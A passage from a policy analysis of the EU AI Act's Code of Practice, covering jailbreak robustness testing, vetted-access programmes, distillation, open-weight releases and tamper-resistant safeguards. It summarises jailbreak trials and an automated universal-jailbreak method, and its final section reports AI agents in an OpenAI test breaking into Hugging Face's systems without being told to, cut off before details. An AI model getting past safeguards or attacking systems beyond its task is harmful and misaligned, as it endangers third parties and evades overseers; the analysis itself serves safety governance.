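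The Code's references favour the narrower reading. Commitment 6 and Commitment 9 (on reporting incidents) cite recital 115, but Commitment 5 does not. If the drafters had meant Commitment 5 to implement part of the cybersecurity duty, they would probably have cited the recital that explains that duty. Recital 115 also calls only for providers to "duly consider" circumvention, which a provider could do by examining the problem and dealing with it as a safety matter.

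The phrase might refer only to circumvention by intruders, rather than jailbreaks by customers. For example, someone who broke into the provider's network could switch off the output filter and then question the model freely. This interpretation fits the rest of the list, which includes leaks, unauthorised access and theft, and it would make the recital and Commitment 6 almost agree. However, the recital does not limit the phrase to intruders.

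The narrower reading seems legally stronger because the article itself does not mention circumvention. A court could still find "cybersecurity protection for the model" broad enough to include the model's resistance to hostile inputs, and the recital would then be a strong reason to choose that meaning.

The choice matters most for a provider whose model is not very dangerous. Suppose an amateur can get past its filters in five minutes, but the model would be of little help to a criminal. Under point (b), the provider can argue that the remaining risk is low and the filters don't matter much. If point (d) also covers jailbreaks, that argument becomes much harder, because the provider needs an adequate level of protection against them regardless.

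### Providers that have not signed and models exempt from Commitment 6

A Signatory with a leading model can mostly ignore this question, because it must meet both commitments whichever duty the AI Office thinks each one serves.

A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, cannot rely on the Code's division to show that it complies. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promised Signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Providers that do not sign give up that certainty, including on the question of jailbreaks.

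Suppose such a provider submits an audit of its data centres and access controls as evidence for point (d), and its jailbreak tests as evidence for point (b). If the AI Office adopts the wider reading, the cybersecurity evidence is incomplete, even though the jailbreak tests are elsewhere in the same file. The provider can avoid this by explaining in its cybersecurity documents how it deals with circumvention and citing the tests. A provider that has never tested its model against jailbreaks has a bigger problem on either reading, because point (a) requires adversarial testing.

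Commitment 6 exempts models less capable than a model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing them. The exemption does not cover Commitment 5, so a Signatory must still make these models' safeguards robust against jailbreaks.

A criminal who can download a better model and remove its refusals has no need to steal the exempt model, but he may still have reason to jailbreak it. The hosted model gives him the use of the provider's computers and ready-made tools such as Claude Code, which a download doesn't include. GTG-1002 sent thousands of requests at its peak without having to run the model itself.

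Point (d) of the Act has no matching exemption. It applies to every general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, including models that lag behind a downloadable one. If the Code meets point (d) partly through Commitment 5, an exempt model still has some cybersecurity protection under the Code. But if point (d) concerns only theft, access and infrastructure, the Code requires no specific measures under that duty for the exempt model, and the provider would depend on the Commission's view that the Code covers Article 55 adequately. Since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, it would be sensible to keep ordinary security controls anyway.

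### How providers test resistance to jailbreaks

Measure 5.1 sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust", but it requires the provider to consider how it distributes the model. The Code's appendices require evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it in the scenario being studied. For espionage, this could mean matching the skill of a state-backed group, which few companies could do alone. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

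After release, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first trial of its classifiers, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could win up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

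Anthropic then built a more usable version and tested it with 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary customers' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points, though running the model took 23.7% more computing. At a 4.4% success rate, someone who could keep making attempts of the same quality would need about 23, on average, to get one answer, so it matters whether the provider notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

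In February 2025 the company opened a public demonstration with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. This is a useful correction to the first trial because it showed that the version practical enough to use could be broken.

Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. A lightweight first check screens all traffic, partly by reading the model's internal signals, and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The new classifiers examine each answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes it harder to hide a harmful request by splitting it up. The system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added about 1% to the computing required. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a jailbreak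 that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

The reductions in cost and refusals are impressive, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker than it looks. The public demonstration yielded one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. Even if attackers found universal jailbreaks in the new system at the same average rate, there would be about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The attackers and the questions also differed, so the two trials are not strictly comparable.

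The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several companies, so its results are more informative about the industry. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. For questions about biological misuse, they needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

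That roughly fortyfold increase would stop many casual attackers, but an expert could still get through in less than one working day. The comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse, and the institute found that protection differed greatly between companies and between types of request. A provider therefore can't assume that strong protection against questions about pathogens means strong protection against hacking.

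Hours of human effort may soon stop being a useful measure of robustness. In February 2026, researchers at the institute described *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers without starting from a human-written one. The attack needed a very large number of attempts, and the classifiers flagged many of them. A filter that checks each message separately would keep blocking attempts until one got through, but a provider that looks for patterns across an account could stop the attack much earlier.

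Anthropic also caught GTG-1002 through patterns across an account, and the classifier trials reveal little about how well a provider would detect such patterns. The trials measure whether an attacker can get an answer that the model should never give, but GTG-1002 mostly asked for things that Claude may properly do for a real security tester. A better test for that kind of misuse would hide a simulated attack among legitimate customers and measure how much the attackers achieve before the provider stops them. The comparable figure for the real campaign is how long the group had been at work before anyone noticed, which Anthropic's report does not give.

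## Claude Mythos Preview and release to vetted users only

A provider can also guard against customers like GTG-1002 by vetting applicants before giving them access. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic announced on 7 April that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic had an interest in making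 its model sound impressive, but the software's maintainers had already patched these flaws, so outsiders can check them more easily than most claims about a model's abilities.

Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that it trusted to block the most dangerous uses, so it decided against a general release. Under Project Glasswing, it gave 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to the model for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own systems. They used it through Anthropic's API and three cloud services, without receiving its weights.

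The restriction was also meant to give defenders time. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), but the company acknowledged that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Unpatched flaws remain open to attackers with similar models, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

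### How access widened

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them.

One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, which *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) describes as a safer model of the same class. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passes some requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, as VKTR reports.

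Anthropic probably settled for less precise safeguards than it had wanted, which would explain why the two announcements seem inconsistent at first. It had wanted safeguards that would stop attackers and still let defenders work, but Fable 5 blocked work that could serve either.

Both models became unavailable on 12 June, according to an update to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the White House had ordered a ban on their use by foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, and that Anthropic responded by pausing access for everyone. Anthropic, however, described the directive as an order to suspend all access. If Bloomberg Government is right, Anthropic probably paused access for everyone because it had no reliable way to tell which customers were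 foreign. It later restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, with the government's approval.

In August the company tried giving customers the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but could not ask it to write an attack. This removes most opportunities for a jailbreak, but an attacker could still use a list of flaws in widely used software. The safety of this approach therefore depends largely on whether customers scan only code they own.

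Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Security that organisations must attest to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Multi-factor login; access keys replaced every seven days |
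| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | The same, plus phishing-resistant login, company devices and email domains, controls on outgoing network traffic, background checks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |

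An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier.

Anthropic can also turn away an honest applicant. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel an organisation to hand over access. Anthropic might therefore reject a company with excellent security because the company's government could force it to share its account.

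### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public but restricted some of its abilities. On 1 September 2026 it named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it began the release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists "GPT-6 Cyber" for one cybersecurity test and Astra for most other subjects, which suggests that OpenAI also has a separate version for cybersecurity.

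In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely. That denied people its harmless uses, but the protection did not depend on a filter recognising a dangerous request. Astra and Fable 5 give customers most of what the model can do, but the provider has to rely on refusals and filters, which testers have often got past. By the autumn, both companies had settled on much the same arrangement, in which the public got a version that blocks some requests and vetted users got one with fewer blocks.

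### A safety mitigation built from security tools

The Code of Practice lists staged access, starting with vetted users, among its examples of safety mitigations. That classification is right, because the restriction limits who can get dangerous help from the model but does nothing to stop a thief who already has the weights. To defeat the restriction, though, an attacker has to get past identity checks, logins and the defences on a partner's laptops, which are all security tools.

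Restricting access to a model also changes what counts as an intrusion. Almost anyone can open an account for a public chatbot, so a criminal who asks it for an exploit is a customer misusing the service. If only 25 named people at a company may use a model, anyone else who sends it the same request has gained unauthorised access, which Commitment 6 explicitly mentions.

The commitment's opening words cover unauthorised access in general, although most of Appendix 4 concerns the weights, which someone using a stolen login does not access. A careful Signatory would treat deciding who may use the model as a safety matter under Commitment 5, and protecting that access as part of both commitments.

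Who does the testing matters more than the labels. Neither evaluators who try to jailbreak Mythos nor red teams who attack Anthropic's own network will discover that a partner's staff share a password. Anthropic enforces some of its rules with software. For example, if an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose the special access. But for background checks and company-controlled devices, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it has them, which is weaker evidence than an inspection.

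OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* describes an opt-in setting for ChatGPT users who face a higher risk of attack. Making the setting optional suits ordinary customers, who mainly put their own data at risk. It would be too weak for a programme of vetted users, because one careless engineer could give a criminal access to abilities that the provider has judged too dangerous for the public.

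The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, recommends evaluating trusted-access programmes separately. This makes sense for Mythos because its vetted users face fewer blocks than Fable's users, so tests of Fable's filters reveal little about it. Tests of what the model can do apply to both, since they share the same weights. For Mythos, the provider needs to know how often it approves the wrong applicant, how often someone steals an approved account, and how much the thief could do before anyone noticed.

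Even a good login system leaves some risk once there are many users. Suppose each of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations filled its 25 places, making about 5,000 users. If each user had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of their account in a year, Anthropic should expect about five stolen accounts a year. If better logins cut that chance to 1 in 10,000, there would still be about a 39% chance of at least one stolen account in any year.

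Monitoring is the main defence after a theft of this kind, and it depends on records. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. But organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can join without any data retention, so Anthropic would have no stored conversations to search if one of their accounts were stolen. Anthropic is building a system that would run automated checks on data in the customer's own storage.

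### Did outsiders get into Mythos Preview?

The restriction may have failed on the day Anthropic announced the model. The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report of 21 April that a small group from a private Discord channel had been using Mythos Preview regularly since then. The group had apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Fortune (2026), also relying on Bloomberg, adds that one member was a contractor for Anthropic and that the guess drew on information hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

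Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that people outside the approved group could use the model. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic's statement is compatible with Bloomberg's account but does not confirm it.

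If Bloomberg is right, the group did not jailbreak the model or steal its weights. A contractor who misuses legitimate access fits the Code's description of an insider threat. The group would also have got in through a supplier, a weak point that Appendix 4 does not cover. Two weeks of continued use would suggest poor monitoring.

Anthropic did not confirm how the group got in, so a hypothetical case is a safer way to trace the two commitments step by step. In it, an engineer at a water company has Red Team Access. A thief infects her laptop with malware and takes over a session she has already opened, which even a phishing-resistant login does not prevent.

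| Step in the hypothetical case | What happens to the safeguards | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The thief takes over the engineer's session | The partner's account security fails | 5, because staged access depends on it, and arguably 6, because the access is unauthorised |
| He asks for code to exploit a flaw in another company's system | The model helps, because writing exploits is normal work for this account | 5 |
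| He sends hundreds of requests about systems the water company does not own | Monitoring flags the account and Anthropic suspends it | 5 |
| He tries to get from the account to the servers that hold the weights | Access controls stop him | 6 |

Anthropic can end this attack by suspending one account, but the thief keeps any exploit the model has already written. The company might then have to warn the owners of the vulnerable system, much as it notified the organisations that GTG-1002 attacked.

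A model released only to vetted users would probably fall under the AI Act if any of those users were in the Union. The Act covers supplying a model for use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, even if the customer does not pay and the model is not released to the general public.

### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the dispute is about rivals who do it without permission.

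On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that are banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

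Many of the requests looked innocent. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gave the rival examples for teaching its own model to reason. Anthropic detected the campaigns because thousands of similar requests arrived from coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

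Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the three companies with high confidence, using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, what other firms had seen. Its post describes this evidence but includes no records outsiders could check. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calls the rivals' gains "meaningful" and "substantial", though the company could not measure them precisely.

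None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. Others have since answered similar charges. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, released in July. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, who attributed the charges to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* raises a fairer objection, that the American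 companies also face accusations of training on other people's work without permission.

The alleged copying grew during the year. Anthropic's September misuse report, which also described the Russia-linked hackers, attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Two days before the report, the FBI and other American agencies had named six Chinese companies in an alert about distillation. The alert adds some weight to Anthropic's account, although the agencies are hardly neutral in a contest between the United States and China.

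### Is distillation model theft?

Commitment 6 covers theft of the model, and it could reasonably be read to cover distillation too. Distillation gives a rival abilities that were expensive to develop, and the original provider cannot take them back. Anthropic also argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread without them.

The comparison with stolen weights is weak in one important respect, because someone collecting answers through a public interface gets only what the refusals and filters let through. According to Anthropic's February post, the three companies targeted reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, not weapons. Programming skill helps with hacking, so there is still some risk, but the post includes no tests showing what the copied models could do or which safeguards they lacked.

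Anthropic accused the companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had alleged violations of "corporate law", but the post contains no such allegation. A breach of contract can be serious, but it is not necessarily theft of a model.

"Unauthorised access" is a better fit, since the customers allegedly hid their identities and locations. But if a false identity were enough, Commitment 6 would also have applied to GTG-1002's operators when they posed as a security firm. Much ordinary misuse would then become a security matter, and the Code's separation of the two commitments would serve little purpose. Distillation from a public model is better handled under Commitment 5 where it could create a systemic risk, and otherwise left to contracts and the courts.

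Appendix 4.3 does not change this conclusion. It requires Signatories to harden the interfaces that reach unreleased weights, and lists limits on the rate of output as one way to make exfiltration harder. A public API is arguably such an interface, because every answer comes from the weights. But the limit is meant to stop the weights from getting out, so it would be more directly relevant if an attacker used many carefully chosen requests to reconstruct some of them.

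Rate limits can slow distillation, but a limit on each account is easy to avoid by using more accounts. The February campaigns spread 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts, or fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Alibaba's alleged campaign was more concentrated, peaking at almost three million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts. With a limit of 200 a day per account, it would have needed about 15,000 accounts to keep up that pace. That would have raised its costs, but one reseller network was already larger than that. The limit would also have stopped legitimate customers whose agents send hundreds of requests a day, so providers also need to look for coordination between accounts.

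The case for applying Commitment 6 is stronger for a model restricted to vetted users. A rival that set up a fake security firm and passed Anthropic's checks would have bypassed the access restriction and could collect answers about hacking that the public version blocks. Fable's filters seem to have kept at least one company from collecting such answers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, found its defences too hard to break and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

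## Models whose weights anyone can download

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, so no one needs to steal them. Mistral, a French company that has signed the Code of Practice, published the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, in October 2026.

### The release of Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a preview through its API on 6 October, and its *Changelog* (2026) described the open weights as "coming soon". Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions*, which uses the model's nickname, gave 27 October as the release date. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral's examples run the model on eight graphics processors, more than a home computer can provide, but a criminal group could rent them.

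Before publishing the weights of Large 4, Mistral had security companies, vetted partners and state authorities test the model. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* reports that they tested a version with limited moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This was sensible, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the moderation.

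There were 17 working days between the preview and the release, fewer than the 20 the Code suggests for most evaluations, though some partners may have started earlier. The released version also had three more weeks of reinforcement learning than the preview, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), so the partners may have tested a weaker model than the public received. If the Code's safety chapter covers Large 4, Measure 7.6 required Mistral to reassess the changed model and update its report to the AI Office before the release.

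Mistral reported that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of harmful requests in three public tests (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm), and called this the highest rate among open models. None of these tests retrains the model, so the result applies only to the weights as Mistral released them. The company also warned that the download does not include the safeguards on its API, and that anyone who hosts the model must add their own.

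### Does Large 4 fall in the systemic-risk category?

Article 55 and the Code's safety chapter apply to Large 4 only if it is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. According to news.at, Mistral's documents don't give the model's classification. Mistral lists the previous model, Large 3, as a "General Purpose AI Model", but that doesn't show whether Large 3 is in the systemic-risk category, because every model in that category is also a general-purpose model.

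The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, and the training operations for Mistral's Large 4 can be roughly estimated. The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, bases some of its own estimates on the quantity of hardware and the length of training. Each Grace Blackwell processor can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. At a third of that speed, all 3,800 together would reach 10^25 operations in about 37 days.

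Another estimate is based on the amount of training text. Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its parameters at a time, and training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). The model would therefore cross the threshold after about 32 trillion tokens, which is a lot of text but not unusual for a leading model. Training a model of this size also usually takes months, so Large 4 has probably crossed the threshold, but neither estimate proves it.

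A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not pose systemic risks. Mistral would have an argument, because at least five Chinese open models scored higher than the preview on a general index. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Publishing the weights does not take a model out of the category. The Act relieves some open-source models of certain duties, but not those with systemic risk.

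### When the security duty ends

Commitment 6 of the Code, as published by the European Commission, says a Signatory must maintain its security mitigations until the model's parameters are "publicly available for download or securely deleted". Once the weights are on Hugging Face, tighter security for the provider's own copy would protect nobody. Until then, the security duty protects the provider's freedom to decide whether and when to publish. If someone had leaked Large 4 on 10 October, the testing meant to inform its release would have come too late.

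A provider that withdraws a closed model from sale but keeps the weights in an archive must go on protecting the archive until it deletes the weights, unless the model becomes exempt first.

The duty probably also applies separately to each version of a model. Mistral gives selected partners, such as Orange Cyberdefense, a specialised variant of Large 4. If that variant has its own unpublished weights, releasing the ordinary version does not make them public. Someone who stole them would not have to remove refusals and might also gain abilities that the public version lacks.

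The wording applies no matter who publishes the weights. If a thief posted a closed model's weights online, the weights would be publicly available for download, and on a literal reading the provider's duty to protect them would end. The provider would still have to report the theft and could face an investigation into how it happened.

Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, still applies after the weights are published. A provider can keep filtering requests on its own API and offer tools to people who host the model themselves. It can also look for misuse without access to their conversations. The methods suggested in Measure 3.5 include monitoring software repositories, known malware and public forums. This might reveal that criminals are using the model, but the provider could not ban them.

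Withdrawal and recall, the Code's remedies for an unacceptable risk, also become much less effective once other people have copies of the model. The-geek.ru's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами* reports that Mistral promotes this as an advantage because nobody can switch the model off centrally. That benefits European customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. The same article quotes Rafe Pilling, a threat analyst at the security company Sophos, who thinks advanced models need monitoring and controls wherever they come from.

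### What an argument for release can rest on

The provider of a closed model can argue that filters, monitoring and bans keep the risk from a dangerous model acceptable, while the provider of an open model has to assume that an attacker will remove any safeguard that can be removed. The open provider's argument can therefore rest only on the model's capabilities, any limits that retraining cannot easily undo, and the decision whether to publish the weights.

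Measure 7.3 requires a comparison between the risk with mitigations and the risk from the model's full capabilities. For a downloadable model, the two estimates should be close. If they are far apart, the provider is probably relying on safeguards that a user can remove.

The provider also needs a larger safety margin. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to allow for capability improvements after the assessment, and anyone can improve an open model by training it further or connecting it to better tools. The provider cannot make up for an underestimate later by adding a filter.

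Mistral could argue that its release adds little risk because people could already download stronger models. This argument is reasonable for a single release, but every provider can make it by pointing to the previous release. Ten releases that each add a little can together greatly increase what criminals can download, without any company having to justify the total increase.

Downloadable models also have benefits, particularly in cybersecurity. Mistral argues that a provider's refusals can block legitimate research, and that losing access to a model during an attack is a security risk. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, the company also says that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, which is the kind of work closed models refuse. The ability to prove a flaw is real also helps attackers, and Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier.

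### How soon a closed model becomes exempt

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best models by about four months. Models inferior to a downloadable one are exempt from Commitment 6, so even a leading model could become exempt fairly quickly.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the average lag held, an open model would match Astra around 3 January 2027, and Astra would become exempt when an open model surpassed it. A thief who copied Astra's weights on 1 October could use them for about three months before anyone could download a model as good. By February, stealing them would bring little benefit for a great risk, because an equally good model would already be available to download.

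But a model does not become exempt just because time has passed. Four months is an average for general ability, and OpenAI would have to identify a specific open model that is better than Astra. By then it would also have newer models to protect, probably on the same servers. The exemption therefore helps a company that is already behind much more than one that is always at the frontier.

Stronger open models already existed on 6 October, so Mistral's Large 4 was arguably exempt from Commitment 6 from the first day of its preview. The Code would then not have required Mistral to protect the weights during the weeks when its partners were testing whether the weights were safe to publish. That result is strange, but it follows from the rule if "inferior" refers to overall ability.

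### What counts as "inferior"

The Code does not define "inferior", and one model is rarely better or worse than another at everything. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. On the company's general index, the Large 4 preview scored 38, against 46 for the Chinese open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Results are more mixed on its Cyber Index, which measures how well a model finds, reproduces and fixes software flaws.

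| Model | Weights on 6 October 2026 | Cyber Index | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 preview | Not yet public | 50 | 51% | 16% | 82% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Public | 56 | 63% | 26% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Public | 50 | 56% | 20% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 33 | 63% | 37% | 0% |

Large 4 scored below MiMo on the general index and the Cyber Index, but not on CyberGym, which requires a model to reproduce a real flaw and then repair it. Hardly any model would qualify for the exemption if it had to score lower on every test. But if scoring lower on a general index were enough, a company could leave the world's best model for biology unprotected because it was mediocre at programming.

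It makes more sense to compare models separately for each systemic risk, because the Code's recitals call for interpreting every commitment in light of the aim to assess and mitigate systemic risks. But a provider could argue, with some support from the wording, that the drafters meant overall capability. The exemption lacks the phrase "with regard to the same systemic risk", which the Code uses elsewhere when comparing models.

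The exemption also requires a single open model to be clearly superior to the closed one. Suppose one open model surpasses a closed model in biology and another surpasses it in hacking. A criminal could download both and would have little reason to steal the closed model, but the closed model would probably not be exempt, because neither open model alone is clearly superior to it.

Astra's scores show why a provider must not count refusals as lack of ability. Astra scored zero on CyberGym because it declined the tasks. The Cyber Index matches the average of the three tests, so that zero puts Astra far below MiMo. On the other two tests, Astra averages 50% and MiMo 44.5%. Astra is OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and a thief could train away its refusals, but someone who relied on the index alone would exempt it from protection against theft. A fair comparison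 needs versions of both models that do not refuse.

### Can any safeguard survive fine-tuning?

A provider could publish a capable model with more confidence if a safeguard survived fine-tuning. When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it assumed that none would. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before its release.

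OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking competitions. In both fields, the modified model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability level. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to publish the weights.

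This test suits an open model because it does not depend on refusals. But OpenAI tested its own model against its own threshold, and people who have the weights can keep trying with methods that did not exist in 2025. The result also applies only to gpt-oss, and the open models of late 2026 are much more capable and need their own tests.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tested whether a model could resist retraining if it had never learned the dangerous material. The researchers used a list of terms and then a classifier to remove text related to biological threats from the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, then tried to teach the missing knowledge to those trained on the filtered data.

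The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (roughly 2,500 ordinary books) of text related to biological threats. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps. The filtered models showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. An attacker who has the right scientific papers can therefore get around part of the protection without retraining the model. The models were also far smaller than Large 4, and the researchers measured knowledge related to biological threats, not whether anyone could build a weapon with the model's help.

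Two later studies address practical problems with filtering, the first being that a filter for trillions of words will miss some dangerous text. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues directed what a model learned from biology texts into a reserved set of weights, which they then switched off. This worked better than ordinary filtering when some texts were mislabelled. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a common method of removing knowledge from a trained model. But the model was very small and was trained only on Wikipedia.

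The other problem is whether filtering still works on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. The filter had a larger effect on larger models. For the largest ones, reaching a given level of medical ability would have taken about 7,000 times as much compute as without the filter. This trend is encouraging for frontier models, but the largest models tested were far smaller than those.

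Filtering training data is better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking. A model can be a good programmer or office assistant without detailed knowledge of pathogens, but it can hardly be good at finding and repairing software flaws without knowing how attackers exploit them. Mistral trained Large 4 on increasingly difficult programming and cybersecurity tasks because customers want those skills. If such a model became too dangerous for criminals to have, filtering its training data would also make it much less useful to defenders, and the provider's most reliable safety mitigation would be to withhold the weights.

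## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

Withholding a model's weights does not protect others from what the model does while its developer is testing it. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data sets. Nobody had told the agents to attack the company, and the model had not been stolen.

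### The test and the escape

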